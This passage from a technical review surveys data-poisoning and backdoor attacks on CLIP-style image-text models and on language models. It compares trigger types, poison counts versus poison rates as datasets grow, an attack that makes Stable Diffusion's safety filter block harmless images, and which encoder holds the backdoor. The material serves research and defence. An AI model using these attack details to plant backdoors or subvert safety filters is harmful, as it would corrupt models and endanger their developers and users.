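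Hu, Liao and colleagues (2025) report measurements in *C^2 Attack* that agree with this. They fine-tuned one CLIP image classifier on clean images and another on images that included a patch backdoor, then listed the five concepts that best described the output of each of four attention heads, with and without the patch in the input. Adding the patch left 17 of the 20 concepts unchanged in the clean model, but only six in the backdoored model. Five of those six belonged to a single head, while all five concepts changed in another head in the same layer. A backdoor can apparently control the model's output without changing everything the model computes about the image.

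### Blended, warped and truthfully captioned triggers

A patch is only one possible trigger. Bansal and colleagues compared four attacks on CC3M, each with 1,500 poisoned pairs (a poison rate of 0.05%) and the target label "banana". They calculated the success rate only on images of other classes, so correctly labeled bananas didn't raise it.

The patch, here made of random pixel values, reached 99.94%. The blended trigger, which mixes every image with random noise $n$, reached 99.45%:

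$$
x' = 0.8\,x + 0.2\,n
$$

The third trigger slightly warps the image by shifting its pixels, without adding a pattern, and it reached 99.17%. The poisoned models' clean accuracy ranged from 18.3% to 19.3%, so a developer who checked only clean accuracy would have had no reason to prefer one model over another.

The fourth attack kept the original, truthful captions. Bansal and colleagues put a patch on 1,500 images whose captions already contained the word "banana". The success rate fell to 83.58%, probably because the patch was no longer the only clue and the model could also match each image to its caption by the banana it showed.

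An attacker who controls only the images can use truthful captions, but this limits the choice of target label. "Banana" is convenient because at least 1,500 CC3M captions contain it. Scaling Yao and colleagues' count up to the size of CC3M implies fewer than 90 usable captions for more than half of the ImageNet classes. To target one of those classes, the attacker would have to publish more pictures with truthful captions.

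The blended trigger is probably visible, although Bansal and colleagues call both it and the warped trigger invisible. Mixing in 20% noise can change a pixel by up to a fifth of the full brightness range, or 51 of 255 levels. *CLIP-Inspector* (2026), a study of backdoor detection, describes its own blended trigger as "not imperceptible", with changes of at least 40 levels, whereas *BadCLIP++* calls a blend with the same 20% weight imperceptible. Visibility matters less in a scrape that nobody reviews than in a dataset that people check by eye. Resizing is a more practical problem for fine noise on the web, because shrinking a photograph averages neighbouring pixels. Averaging 16 pixels into one reduces the spread of the noise to a quarter.

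The near-perfect scores also don't hold in every set-up. Huang and colleagues tested more triggers, again on CC3M with "banana" as the target, using two image encoders, ResNet-50 and the vision transformer ViT-B/16. They searched roughly for the lowest poison rate that gave a high success rate, so the poison rates differ between rows. Their blended trigger mixed in a picture of Hello Kitty instead of noise.

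| Trigger | ResNet-50: success (poison rate) | ViT-B/16: success (poison rate) |
|---|---|---|
| Patch | 100.0% (0.01%) | 99.8% (0.1%) |
| Blended picture | 75.9% (0.1%) | 95.8% (0.1%) |
| Warping | 83.8% (0.1%) | 12.2% (0.1%) |
| Faint stripes over the image | 67.3% (0.1%) | 82.9% (0.1%) |
| Instagram-style colour filter | 78.7% (0.1%) | 41.4% (0.1%) |
| Patch with truthful captions | 95.0% (0.07%) | 19.0% (0.07%) |

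Only the patch worked almost every time on both encoders. Warping and truthful captions did well on ResNet-50 but mostly failed on the transformer. On ResNet-50, the blended and warped triggers did worse than in the *CleanCLIP* experiments, even though the poison rate was twice as high. Huang and colleagues' compute budget implies about one trained model per result, so some of these differences may be due to chance. But chance alone is unlikely to explain a gap as large as the one for warping, from 83.8% to 12.2%. There is good evidence that CLIP-style models are easy to backdoor with patches, but much less evidence for subtler triggers.

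Huang and colleagues also trained models on data that contained the patch, filter and warping triggers at once. At a total poison rate of 0.1%, the success rate on ResNet-50 was 79.5% when all three triggers shared a target label and 74.7% when each had its own. Several attackers could therefore poison the same scraped dataset independently, and their backdoors would not necessarily cancel out.

Patches and blended images remain standard test cases. *GARD* (2026) proposes a defence and tests it on both, along with triggers optimised for a particular model.

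### Natural objects as triggers

Many ordinary photographs already have a colour filter. An object or a kind of scene could in principle also serve as the trigger, and the attacker would then not need to edit any image.

CC3M may contain such a trigger by accident. Huang and colleagues found 798 similar images with the same caption, "the birthday cake with candles in the form of number icon". These made up about 0.03% of their copy of the dataset, three times the poisoning rate at which their patch attack succeeded. They then searched for a pattern that would make a trained model give other images this label, and recovered one that resembled the birthday cakes. The pattern worked on 92.38% of ImageNet test images when they pasted it onto them and tested their own model. A pattern recovered the same way from a public OpenCLIP model, trained on a larger collection of about 12 million pairs,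 worked on 98.92%.

These percentages don't prove that the model has a backdoor, because the search optimises the pattern to produce the label, and such optimisation can find patterns that fool a model with no backdoor. The pattern's resemblance to the repeated cakes is better evidence than the success rates. If this interpretation is right, a few hundred near-identical web images sharing one caption can create a backdoor without any attacker.

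Hu and colleagues propose a deliberate version, the Concept Confusion Attack. A concept extractor gives each image $x$ a score $c(x)_k$ for how strongly it expresses concept $k$, such as water. The attacker chooses one concept and a threshold $\sigma$, then assigns the target label to every training image with $c(x)_k \ge \sigma$, without changing its pixels. In their illustration, an image of a duck on water has a score of 0.92 for water, and the backdoored model classifies it as a boat.

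They report success rates of 100% for each of ten concepts on CIFAR-10, about 93% to 96% on CIFAR-100 (100 classes), and 90% to 94% on Tiny-ImageNet (200 classes). Clean accuracy fell by less than three percentage points in every case. In a test of three of the concepts on CIFAR-10, success stayed at or near 100% when they relabelled as few as 50 images (0.1%). For the main experiments, the text gives a poison rate of 1%, but an appendix gives 99%. The 99% may refer to the threshold's percentile, since the top 1% of scores begins at the 99th percentile.

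Hu and colleagues assume the attacker fully controls the training process, which makes the attacker much more powerful than one who only poisons scraped data. They start from a finished CLIP image encoder, attach a classification head, and fine-tune the head and the last nine layers on labelled images. This training uses no captions or text encoder. The results show that a CLIP image encoder can learn a trigger of this kind, but they don't show that someone could plant one by publishing images.

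It is also unclear how natural the triggers are. One of the CIFAR-10 concepts is "oven", but CIFAR-10 contains only animals and vehicles, so the images with the highest oven scores must contain some other feature that the extractor associates with the word. An attacker could not count on activating this trigger by photographing a cat in front of an oven. Where the concept and the target label are both "airplane", a high success rate means little, because most images that strongly express the concept probably show airplanes anyway.

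The closest evidence for an attacker who can only add data is the fine-tuning experiment in which Yang, He and colleagues linked aeroplanes to sheep. The model made the same error on new aeroplane photographs, so the category "aeroplane" had itself become a trigger. This attack would be harder against a model trained from scratch on a web scrape, because the scrape would also contain thousands of aeroplanes with accurate captions, whereas a checkerboard patch would not appear in other, accurately captioned images.

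## How many poisoned pairs are needed

Within one dataset, the poison count determines the poison rate, since 300 pairs in CC3M are always 0.01% of it. The same count gives a different rate only when the dataset grows. Suppose 300 poisoned pairs are enough to backdoor a model trained on 3 million pairs, and the developer then switches to a scrape of 5 billion. Those 300 pairs would be 0.000006% of the new dataset.

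If the attack needs a fixed rate, the attacker must now place 500,000 pairs instead of 300, almost 1,700 times as many, and each needs a picture on a page that the crawler collects. If the attack needs a fixed count, 300 pairs are still enough, although they make up only one pair in 17 million. The attack may even get easier for someone who controls only images, because a larger scrape offers more captions to choose from. A label that appears in 30 captions per million pairs would appear in about 150,000 captions in the larger scrape.

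The truth could also lie between these two cases. If an attack needs $k_0$ pairs in a dataset of size $N_0$, the number it needs in a dataset of size $N$ can be written as

$$
k(N) = k_0\left(\frac{N}{N_0}\right)^{\alpha}
$$

If $\alpha = 0$, the attack needs the same number of poisoned pairs whatever the size of the dataset, and if $\alpha = 1$, it needs the same fraction of the dataset. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the number needed would rise from 300 to about 12,200. Nobody has measured $\alpha$ for CLIP-style models, but several experiments narrow the range of likely values.

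### Changing the size of the dataset

Carlini and Terzis ran the most direct test of how dataset size affects the attack. Larger datasets would have cost too much, so they used subsets of CC3M. They trained eight models per setting, kept the patch in the upper left corner, and recorded the backdoor z-score, which measures how similar the embeddings of triggered images become. With 300 poisoned pairs, the score stayed almost constant from 50,000 training pairs to 3 million, while the poison rate fell from 0.6% to 0.01%. With 75 poisoned pairs, it was just as high up to 1 million training pairs but dropped at 2 million and 3 million. They infer that once an attacker has inserted enough pairs, the dataset can grow without weakening the attack.

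The count might matter more than the rate because every poisoned pair comes up once per epoch. In 30 epochs, the model trains on 300 poisoned pairs a total of 9,000 times, however large the dataset is. Growing the dataset only spreads them out. With 1,024 pairs per batch, there are about six poisoned pairs in every batch at 50,000 training pairs, and about one in every ten batches at 3 million. Training on the clean batches in between has more time to undo what the model learned from the poisoned pairs, but it probably undoes little, because no clean image contains the patch.

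However, the results also fit a different rule, in which a backdoor needs a minimum poisoning rate of, say, 0.005%, and extra pairs beyond that add little. The attack with 75 pairs still worked in a dataset of one million pairs (a rate of 0.0075%) but had weakened in two million (0.00375%). The attack with 300 pairs never went below 0.01%, and would have reached 0.00375% only in a dataset of 8 million. If this rule is correct, $\alpha$ is 1, and Carlini and Terzis's dataset was too small to show it.

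But a minimum rate can't be the whole explanation, because it would let two or three pairs backdoor a model trained on 50,000. Yao and colleagues tested this kind of case with attacks that work through captions, holding the poison rate fixed while varying the size of the dataset. Success rose steeply once the dataset was large enough to contain enough poisoned pairs, then levelled off, whereas it would not have changed if only the rate mattered. This fits a minimum count, although a model trained on a small dataset is also worse at everything else, including learning from false captions.

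The minimum number of poisoned pairs also depends on how the victim trains the model. In Carlini and Terzis's experiment, 75 poisoned pairs in 3 million produced only a weak backdoor. In Bansal and colleagues' experiment, the same number worked almost as well as 1,500, which raised the attack's success rate by less than five percentage points.

Bansal and colleagues also varied the amount of training data while keeping 1,500 poisoned pairs. The attack succeeded 99.73% of the time with 500,000 training pairs, 98.85% with 1.5 million and 99.94% with 3 million. These results don't strongly support a fixed count, because 1,500 is 20 times the number that already worked in 3 million pairs, so a sixfold dilution could hardly have weakened the attack. Finding out how the required number grows would mean repeating the experiment near the point of failure, with perhaps 10 to 75 poisoned pairs.

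### Larger models are easier to backdoor

Developers who collect more data usually train larger models on it, so the effect of model size matters too. Carlini and Terzis varied model size separately, again training eight models per size. They never backdoored a model with 1 million parameters. At 5 million, results varied widely, with a z-score of 5.4 in one model and 0.3 in another. At 30 million, about the size of the model in their other experiments, every z-score fell between 5.1 and 5.9.

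A small model uses most of its limited capacity on ordinary pairs, because learning them lowers its loss far more than learning a pattern that occurs in one pair out of 10,000. A larger model can learn both. The small model's resistance to the backdoor is of no practical use to a developer, because the same lack of capacity makes the model less accurate.

The erratic results at 5 million parameters are a reason to be careful with averages. An average success rate of 50% can mean that each model fails on half the triggered images, or that half the models have a complete backdoor and the rest have none. In the second case, someone who trains a single model will get a result far from the average.

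The three sizes are all far below those of current models, so the trend may not continue at the same pace. Still, it gives no evidence that scaling up helps the defender. If larger models need fewer examples to learn a trigger, that would offset some or all of the dilution from the extra clean data.

### One model trained on LAION-400M

Only one experiment has tested poisoning at the scale of the original CLIP. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, trained a model on LAION-400M, a dataset more than 100 times the size of CC3M. They also gave the attacker less power than Carlini and Terzis did. The attacker could not change captions and could replace only images on expired domains that were cheap to buy.

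They tested two kinds of targeted poisoning. To change an object label, they chose ten ImageNet classes that each appeared in at least 1,000 captions on those domains. For the class "apple", they took 1,000 pairs whose captions contained the word and replaced every image with the same unrelated photograph, which a clean model wouldn't call an apple. This produces the same kind of data as the attack on CC3M, except that the attacker finds captions other people have written.

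The other attack targeted the unsafe-content filter that comes with the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.4. The filter compares a picture's CLIP embedding with a list of unsafe concepts and blocks the picture if its similarity to any of them passes a threshold. Carlini and colleagues chose ten harmless pictures and tried to get the filter to block them. For each one, they found 1,000 pairs that LAION's metadata marked as unsafe and replaced the images in those pairs with the harmless picture. They did not try to get an unsafe picture past the filter.

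They made all the replacements in a local copy, so nobody else's data changed. Each target had 1,000 poisoned pairs, or 0.00025% of the dataset (the appendix gives 0.000025%, which is ten times too low). The 20 targets together had 20,000 pairs, or 0.005%. Because training at this scale is expensive, they put all 20 attacks into one model, a ViT-B/32 trained with OpenCLIP for 32 epochs on 16 A100 GPUs, with a batch size of 3,072.

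The model gave the attacker's label to six of the ten photographs, and the filter probably blocked nine of the ten harmless pictures. The appendix gives the second figure as 90%, but the main text gives it as "above 90%", which would mean all ten.

The filter may be easier to fool than the classifier because it blocks any picture that comes close enough to a single unsafe concept on its list, whereas the classifier labels a photograph "apple" only if "apple" scores higher than 999 other classes. The attack would matter in practice only if someone built a filter on the poisoned model.

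These results all come from one trained model. Even if the ten targets were independent attempts, six successes out of ten would fit a true rate anywhere from about 26% to 88%, and nine out of ten would fit about 55% to almost 100%. The targets also shared the same random starting weights and order of training data, so the real uncertainty is larger. Carlini and colleagues used the same poison count for every target, so the experiment doesn't show whether fewer than 1,000 would also work. It does show that training on 400 million pairs doesn't by itself prevent targeted poisoning, and that the attacker doesn't have to write any captions. It did not test a backdoor.

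### The results side by side

The table lists the main results for image attacks. For targeted poisoning, the poison counts are per target image. All models were trained from scratch except the one in the last row.

| Poison count | Poison rate | Training data | Attack | Success | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.0001% | CC3M, 3 million | Targeted | 40% | Carlini and Terzis |
| 15 | 0.0001% | YFCC subset, 15 million | Targeted | 20% | Carlini and Terzis |
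| 35 | 0.0035% | CC3M sample, 1 million | Targeted, generated captions | 95.83% | Yao and colleagues |
| 50 | 0.005% | CC3M sample, 1 million | Targeted | 93.75% | Yang, Gao and Mirzasoleiman |
| 1,000 | 0.00025% | LAION-400M | Targeted, object label | 60% | Carlini and colleagues |
| 1,000 | 0.00025% | LAION-400M | Targeted, unsafe-content filter | 90% | Carlini and colleagues |
| 75 | 0.0025% | CC3M, 3 million | Patch backdoor | 95.26% | Bansal and colleagues |
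| about 230 | 0.01% | CC3M, 2.3 million | Patch backdoor | 100% | Huang and colleagues |
| 300 | 0.01% | CC3M, 3 million | Patch backdoor | 50% | Carlini and Terzis |
| 300 | 0.01% | CC3M, 3 million | Patch backdoor | 98.1% | Bansal and colleagues |
| 300 | 0.6% to 0.01% | CC3M, 50,000 to 3 million | Patch backdoor | z-score steady | Carlini and Terzis |
| 75 | below 0.0075% | CC3M, 2 to 3 million | Patch backdoor | z-score falls | Carlini and Terzis |
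| 1,500 | 0.3% | CC3M sample, 500,000 | Patch backdoor | 99.73% | Bansal and colleagues |
| 1,500 | 0.1% | CC3M sample, 1.5 million | Patch backdoor | 98.85% | Bansal and colleagues |
| 1,500 | 0.05% | CC3M, 3 million | Patch backdoor | 99.94% | Bansal and colleagues |
| 1,500 | 0.3% | CC3M sample, 500,000 | Patch backdoor, fine-tuning CLIP | 94.6% | Bansal and colleagues |

The targeted results give little support to a fixed count. If only the count mattered, 15 pairs in the YFCC subset should have done better than three in CC3M, but the success rate was half as high. The poisoning rate was the same in both cases, and Carlini and Terzis's comment that the larger dataset "isn't much harder" to poison applies to that rate rather than to the count. The LAION-400M attack used 2.5 times that poisoning rate and had a success rate of 60%. Together, the three results fit a fixed rate at least as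 well as a fixed count.

The two figures are imprecise and come from different datasets. YFCC's noisier captions could make any association harder to learn, but they probably don't explain the lower figure on their own. Yao and colleagues ran targeted attacks on samples of one million pairs from each dataset, and success with ordinary captions was about the same, 62.5% on CC3M and 66.67% on YFCC.

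Targeted poisoning and backdoors may scale differently, though nobody has tested this. The target photograph of a dog resembles other photographs of dogs, which come with accurate captions. A dataset five times as large has about five times as many of these pairs, all pulling the photograph's embedding back towards "dog". Clean pairs don't contain a backdoor's checkerboard patch, so adding more of them doesn't counteract the patch in the same way. If this is right, $\alpha$ would be small for a patch backdoor and closer to 1 for targeted poisoning.

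### Why similar rates give different success rates

For the patch backdoors in the table, the poisoning rate is a poor predictor of attack success. Reported success at 0.01% ranges from 50% to 100%, and one laboratory reported higher success at 0.0025% than another did at 0.01%.

Captions probably account for much of this, since Carlini and Terzis avoided the template captions that Bansal et al. and Huang et al. used. The clearest evidence that captions matter comes from targeted poisoning, where Yao et al. changed only the captions. With 35 poisoned pairs for each of 24 photographs, the attack succeeded on 23 photographs (95.83%) after the change, up from 15 (62.5%).

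Varied captions also seem to make the attack more effective. Yao and colleagues first generated captions with a standard search method, which tends to produce near-repeats, and the attack worked on 75% of the 24 photographs. When they discarded captions that shared too many words with the others, it worked on 91.67%. This supports Carlini and Terzis's untested argument for a varied caption set, though the difference is only four photographs.

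Batch size and the number of epochs affect how often the model learns from a poisoned pair, and how much each time. With 300 poisoned pairs in 3 million, Carlini and Terzis's recipe of 30 epochs and 1,024 pairs per batch takes about 88,000 training steps, of which roughly 8,600 include a poisoned pair. Bansal and colleagues' recipe of 64 epochs and 128 pairs per batch takes about 1.5 million steps, of which roughly 19,000 include one. Because its batches are smaller, each poisoned pair also has about eight times as much weight in the average that determines the update.

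The studies also used different optimisers, the rules that turn the loss into changes to the weights. Carlini and Terzis used SGD with momentum, while Bansal and colleagues used AdamW, which rescales the update for each weight separately. This rescaling may help the model learn a rare but consistent signal, but neither study tested that. Extra epochs are probably less important when the captions are good, since Yao and colleagues reached 50% success with targeted poisoning by the second of ten epochs.

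Fine-tuning results belong in a separate category because the model is trained on all the poisoned pairs in a short final stage, with no long stretch of clean training afterwards, whereas poisoned pairs in a scrape are scattered among the clean ones throughout training. Bansal and colleagues took OpenAI's CLIP model, which had already been trained on 400 million pairs, and trained it for five more epochs on 500,000 pairs, 1,500 of them poisoned. The backdoor worked on 94.6% of triggered images, and clean accuracy fell only from 59.6% to 58.4%. It would be misleading to describe this as 1,500 poisoned pairs in 400 million.

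Fine-tuning takes little compute and starts from an accurate model, so researchers still often use it to test attacks. *GARD* uses the same 1,500 poisoned pairs in 500,000, a rate of 0.3%, which is 30 times as high as in the best-known attack on CC3M. *Backdooring Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning by Noisy Alignment* (2025) reports results for one attack under both kinds of training. The attack succeeded on 93.1% of images when the model was trained from scratch on 50,000 pairs, on 100% when the researchers fine-tuned CLIP, and on 99% when they fine-tuned SigLIP, a related image-text model. High success in fine-tuning shows that a backdoor is easy to add to a finished model, but it is little help in estimating how many pairs an attacker needs in a web scrape.

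### What language models add

The best evidence that an attack needs a fixed number of poisoned examples, regardless of training set size, comes from language models. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch, using about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter. The largest models therefore trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then gibberish. A successful backdoor makes the model produce gibberish whenever the trigger appears.

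Souly and colleagues inserted 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents and trained three models per setting, 72 in all. They measured success by how much the trigger raised the perplexity (improbability) of the model's output. An increase of 50 meant noticeable gibberish. The attack failed with 100 documents, but with 250 the increase exceeded 200 in models of every size. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest, so a fixed poisoning rate can't explain the results.

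In the main experiment, larger models were trained on more data, and their ability to learn from fewer examples may have offset the dilution of the poison. To separate the two effects, Souly and colleagues also trained the 600-million and 2-billion-parameter models on half and on double the usual amount of text. Changing the amount again had little effect, but it varied only fourfold. When they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a finished chat model, they increased the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000, and the attack's success still depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples.

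The general mechanism should carry over to patch backdoors on CLIP-style models. In both cases the trigger is absent from clean data, so clean examples dilute the association without contradicting it. Carlini and Terzis's results on model size are consistent with this. Targeted poisoning may behave differently, and Souly and colleagues did not test anything like it.

The figure of 250 poisoned documents does not carry over to CLIP-style models. A poisoned document averages 1,680 tokens, several hundred of them gibberish, and the language model learns from each token. A poisoned image-text pair supplies only one match between an image and a caption, and how strongly it changes the model depends on which other captions are in the batch. CLIP training also repeats each pair for dozens of epochs. Making a model produce gibberish is also a cruder goal than making it assign an image one particular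 label out of 1,000. Souly and colleagues caution that more complex behaviour may take more data.

A side experiment by Souly and colleagues could help explain the CLIP results. They resumed training a 6.9-billion-parameter model and varied the number of poisoned examples in each poisoned batch, this time with a trigger that switches the output from English to German. When many shared a batch, the attack needed more of them in total. Souly and colleagues suspect that the model needs a certain number of separate updates on poisoned data. If the same is true of CLIP-style models, small batches would help the attacker by spreading the same pairs over more updates, which fits the higher success rates of Bansal and colleagues. A larger dataset would also help the attacker in one way, by leaving fewer poisoned pairs in the same batch.

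Theory offers less help. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning*, study how a language model's performance on clean text declines as the poison rate $\varepsilon$ rises. In their experiments, the relative increase in perplexity follows a power law:

$$
\Delta(\varepsilon) \approx C\,\varepsilon^{a}
$$

They prove that the exponent $a$ should be 2 under smooth conditions. Poisoning moves the best weights by an amount proportional to $\varepsilon$. The loss is flat at its minimum, so this small move raises it only in proportion to $\varepsilon^2$. A tenfold cut in the poison rate would then reduce the damage a hundredfold. However, the exponents they measured were not whole numbers. They explain this with a simplified regression model in which rare, extreme examples carry much of the information and the exponent depends on the amount of data relative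 to the number of parameters.

Halder and colleagues measure damage to ordinary performance, not the success of a trigger, and use higher poison rates than backdoor studies do, so their results don't predict how many pairs a backdoor needs. Damage to clean performance depends on the poison rate, so for a fixed number of poisoned pairs it shrinks towards zero as the dataset grows. The success of a backdoor may instead depend mainly on the number of poisoned pairs. If so, the same number could be just as effective in a very large scrape as in a small one, and even harder to notice from clean accuracy.

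### Beyond 15 million pairs

The literature lacks an experiment that varies the number of poisoned pairs when training a CLIP-style model on hundreds of millions of pairs. No such study from 2025 or 2026 seems to exist, even for datasets just above 15 million pairs. Recent work has mostly used smaller datasets. Yao and colleagues trained on one million pairs, and *Robust Defense Strategies for Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (2025) used the 3 million pairs in CC3M, citing limited computing resources.

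The computing time required explains much of the gap. At Carlini and Terzis's speed of 600 GPU-hours for 15 million pairs, training one model on 400 million pairs would take about 16,000 GPU-hours, and training eight models at each of five poison counts would take about 640,000. Newer hardware would reduce the total, but it would still be far more than most academic groups can use for one graph.

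Without that sweep, estimates for a dataset of 5 billion pairs depend heavily on $\alpha$. A patch backdoor might need only 75 to 300 pairs if the count is fixed. If the rate is fixed instead, it would need 125,000 pairs at the rate that worked for Bansal and colleagues, or 500,000 at Carlini and Terzis's 0.01%. The range is narrower for targeted poisoning. Scaling up the LAION-400M attack gives 12,500 pairs per photograph at a fixed rate, compared with 1,000 at a fixed count. Even at the fixed rate, an attacker who wants to change the label of one photograph needs to control only one pair in 400,000.

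## Which encoder carries the fault, and where it shows in use

A backdoor matters to a program only if it affects an output the program uses. Most of the success rates so far come from zero-shot classification, which needs both encoders, but many developers use only part of a CLIP-style model. A classifier trained on image embeddings doesn't use the text encoder, and a program that only compares search queries with each other doesn't use the image encoder. Programs that rank images against a typed query, reorder a short list of results, or pick the best of several generated images need the similarity score between image and text.

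Xiang, Yang and Jiang (2026), in *Beyond Native Success*, audited five published attacks. They rebuilt each attack, froze the poisoned model and measured whether the trigger still worked when they used the model in other ways. They left impossible combinations blank, such as an image patch in a text query, instead of counting them as failed attacks.

### Swapping clean and poisoned encoders

To locate a backdoor, Xiang and colleagues paired the image and text encoders of a clean and a poisoned model in all four combinations. If the trigger works whenever the poisoned image encoder is present, the backdoor is in that encoder. The swap makes sense only if both models place their embeddings in the same coordinate system. Models trained from different random weights would not, but every model in the audit started from OpenAI's published weights.

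The table gives the share of attempts that produced the attacker's target. The patch attack copies the one by Carlini and Terzis. BadEncoder alters an image encoder directly, and BadCLIP uses an optimised patch. The last row is Xiang and colleagues' own attack, which changes only the text encoder.

| Attack | Both clean | Only image encoder poisoned | Only text encoder poisoned | Both poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
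| Patch attack | 0.0991 | 0.9999 | 0.0994 | 1.0000 |
| BadEncoder | 0.0988 | 0.9998 | 0.0988 | 0.9998 |
| BadCLIP | 0.0992 | 0.9993 | 0.0994 | 0.9994 |
| Caption poisoning | 0.0013 | 0.0011 | 0.0011 | 0.0009 |
| BadTextTower | 0.0010 | 0.0010 | 0.9910 | 0.9910 |

The first three rows come from CIFAR-10, which has ten equally common classes. An accurate clean model gives the target label to about a tenth of the test images because they really belong to that class, so 0.0994 means that the patch has no effect. Xiang and colleagues also calculate how much of the full effect each encoder reproduces alone. For the image encoder in the patch attack, this is

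$$
\frac{0.9999 - 0.0991}{1.0000 - 0.0991} \approx 0.9999
$$

and for the text encoder it is about 0.0003.

The poisoned text encoder's failure is unsurprising, because it never receives the patch and can't react to a patched photograph unless the image encoder does. The poisoned image encoder worked just as well with a text encoder that had not trained on any poisoned pairs, so it must embed patched images close to where the target label's text embedding already was. An attacker who uses a varied caption set hopes for this outcome.

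However, the copy uses a small vision transformer, ViT-B/32, instead of the original attack's ResNet-50, and its backdoor is much stronger. Nearly all the evidence from the copy comes from ten classes of small images.

Starting from OpenAI's weights may also have influenced which encoder changed. That text encoder had already learned where to place "airplane" in the embedding space from 400 million pairs, so the poisoned data was unlikely to change it much. In a model trained from scratch on a poisoned scrape, both encoders start with random weights, and the text encoder could more easily learn part of the error. The audit doesn't test that case.

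### Classification, search and ranking

With the poisoned model held fixed, the patch attack succeeded on every image, both in zero-shot classification and in a classifier that Xiang and colleagues trained on the image embeddings. Its success rate was 0.0001 in image-text retrieval, where the model matches pictures with texts from a large collection. The BadEncoder and BadCLIP attacks showed the same pattern.

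Search engines could still be vulnerable to patches. Zero-shot classification compares one picture with several texts, while search compares one text with many pictures. A patched photograph that is classified as an airplane must therefore also outrank photographs of real airplanes to come up first in a search. But half of CLIP's loss trains the model to rank pictures for each caption, so training on patched pictures with airplane captions should also push patched pictures up in searches for airplanes.

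The near-zero figure is hard to reconcile with that, and it may reflect the test more than the attack. The audit's definition of image-text retrieval allows the trigger in either the image or the text and counts any promotion of the target concept. In a further test on COCO captions, Xiang and colleagues put the trigger, the made-up word "xbtd", into the query. The patch attack had no effect, as expected, because the model had learned to react to a patch and had never been trained on the word. To exploit a patch backdoor in a search engine, an attacker would put the patch on a picture and wait for people to search for the target label, which the COCO test doesn't cover.

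In BadTextTower, by contrast, the attacker trains the text encoder to treat car queries beginning with "xbtd" as airplane queries, then supplies the finished model. In the COCO test, the trigger raised the share of car queries that ranked an airplane picture first by 52.5 percentage points when the model searched 5,000 candidates, and by 89 points when it reordered a list of ten. When the model chose among pictures from a clean image generator, it picked the attacker's target in all 500 groups, compared with 24.8% for a clean model. A classifier that used only the image embeddings was almost unaffected, at 0.17%.

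These results concern tampering with a finished model, not poisoning scraped training data. But they show why testing only the image encoder is not enough to tell whether a model is safe to use for search.

The fifth attack in the audit is also called BadCLIP, but it needs both a visual trigger and a specially trained text prompt. It succeeds 100% of the time with both and about 10% of the time with only one, which is the same rate as on a clean model. An attacker who only places pictures and captions on the web cannot supply that prompt.

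### When a linear probe escapes

In the audit, classifiers trained on image embeddings gave the attacker's label to 99.98% of patched images, averaged over three runs. This conflicts with Carlini and Terzis's finding that a linear probe, the same kind of classifier, can escape a backdoor that fools the zero-shot classifier.

Both kinds of classifier multiply the image embedding $f(x)$ by one vector per class and choose the class with the highest result:

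$$
\hat{y}_{\text{zero-shot}} = \arg\max_k \,\langle f(x), t_k\rangle, \qquad
\hat{y}_{\text{probe}} = \arg\max_k \,\big(\langle f(x), w_k\rangle + b_k\big)
$$

The vector $t_k$ is the text embedding of class $k$, while $w_k$ and $b_k$ come from training the probe on clean labelled images. Poisoning pulls patched images towards the target label's $t_k$, but nothing pulls them towards its $w_k$. If the patch moves embeddings in a direction in which ordinary photographs hardly differ, training on clean images does little to increase the probe's weight on that direction, so the probe's output may not reflect most of the change. This would explain how a probe can resist the backdoor, though nobody seems to have tested this explanation on these models.

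Several differences between the experiments could explain why the audit's classifiers did not escape:

- **Strength of the backdoor.** Carlini and Terzis's backdoor worked only about half the time even on the zero-shot classifier. Bansal and colleagues' backdoor almost always did, and it also fooled their probe on about nine triggered images in ten. In the audit, both figures are close to 100%.
- **Number of classes.** Carlini and Terzis's probe had only about 50 training photographs for each of 1,000 classes. A patched image that lands somewhere odd then has 999 wrong classes to fall into, compared with nine in CIFAR-10.
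- **Agreement between texts and images.** The audited model classifies about 98% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly without a probe, so its text embeddings already separate the classes almost as well as trained vectors could. In models trained from scratch on CC3M, which get only about a fifth of ImageNet photographs right, $t_k$ and $w_k$ may point in quite different directions.

The strength of the backdoor is the most likely main cause, because across the three studies the attack's success rate against the probes rises with its success rate against the zero-shot classifiers. The probes that stayed safe may have been built on models that only partly learned the backdoor. But the studies also differ in captions, encoders and training data, and none varied one factor at a time.

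Surveys can omit this disagreement. In *Backdoor Attacks on Multi-modal Contrastive Learning*, Kuniyilh and Machacy (2026) describe linear probes as inheriting the backdoor and list a success rate above 90% for Carlini and Terzis's attack. The original paper reports about 50% at its best-known setting, and reports that probes sometimes did not inherit the backdoor. A developer who trains a linear probe on somebody else's image encoder should still not rely on it for protection, because probes did badly against the stronger backdoors.

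### Poison that enters through captions

Some attacks target text searches. In the fine-tuning experiments described earlier, Yang, He and colleagues linked captions about sheep to pictures of aeroplanes, so that searches for sheep returned aeroplanes. The attack needs no trigger, so it affects people making normal searches. The researchers give the example of someone who searches for a child playing with a dog and gets hateful pictures.

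The error carried over to other data. When Yang and colleagues poisoned Visual Genome, a different captioned dataset, and used sheep captions to search the original test pictures, an aeroplane appeared in the top ten for 96% of the captions, compared with 23.2% in the baseline. The attack was weaker on COCO, where they linked boat captions to pictures of dogs. Poisoning 1,420 pairs, about 0.24% of the data, raised the share of captions with a dog in the top ten from 11.6% to 51.6%.

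They then froze one encoder at a time during fine-tuning to see which one the attack needed. Averaged over five runs of the sheep attack, an aeroplane reached the top ten for 95.8% of the captions when both encoders were trainable, 95.5% when only the image encoder was, and 88.3% when only the text encoder was. With OpenAI's unmodified model, the figure was 1.9%. An aeroplane ranked first more often with only the text encoder trainable (25.1%) than with only the image encoder trainable (13%).

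Either encoder can carry this fault, because the poisoned captions are all about sheep and the pictures all show aeroplanes. The model can fit these pairs by moving the embeddings of sheep captions towards those of aeroplane pictures, or the reverse. With a patch, the regular pattern is only in the images, so only the image encoder can react to it.

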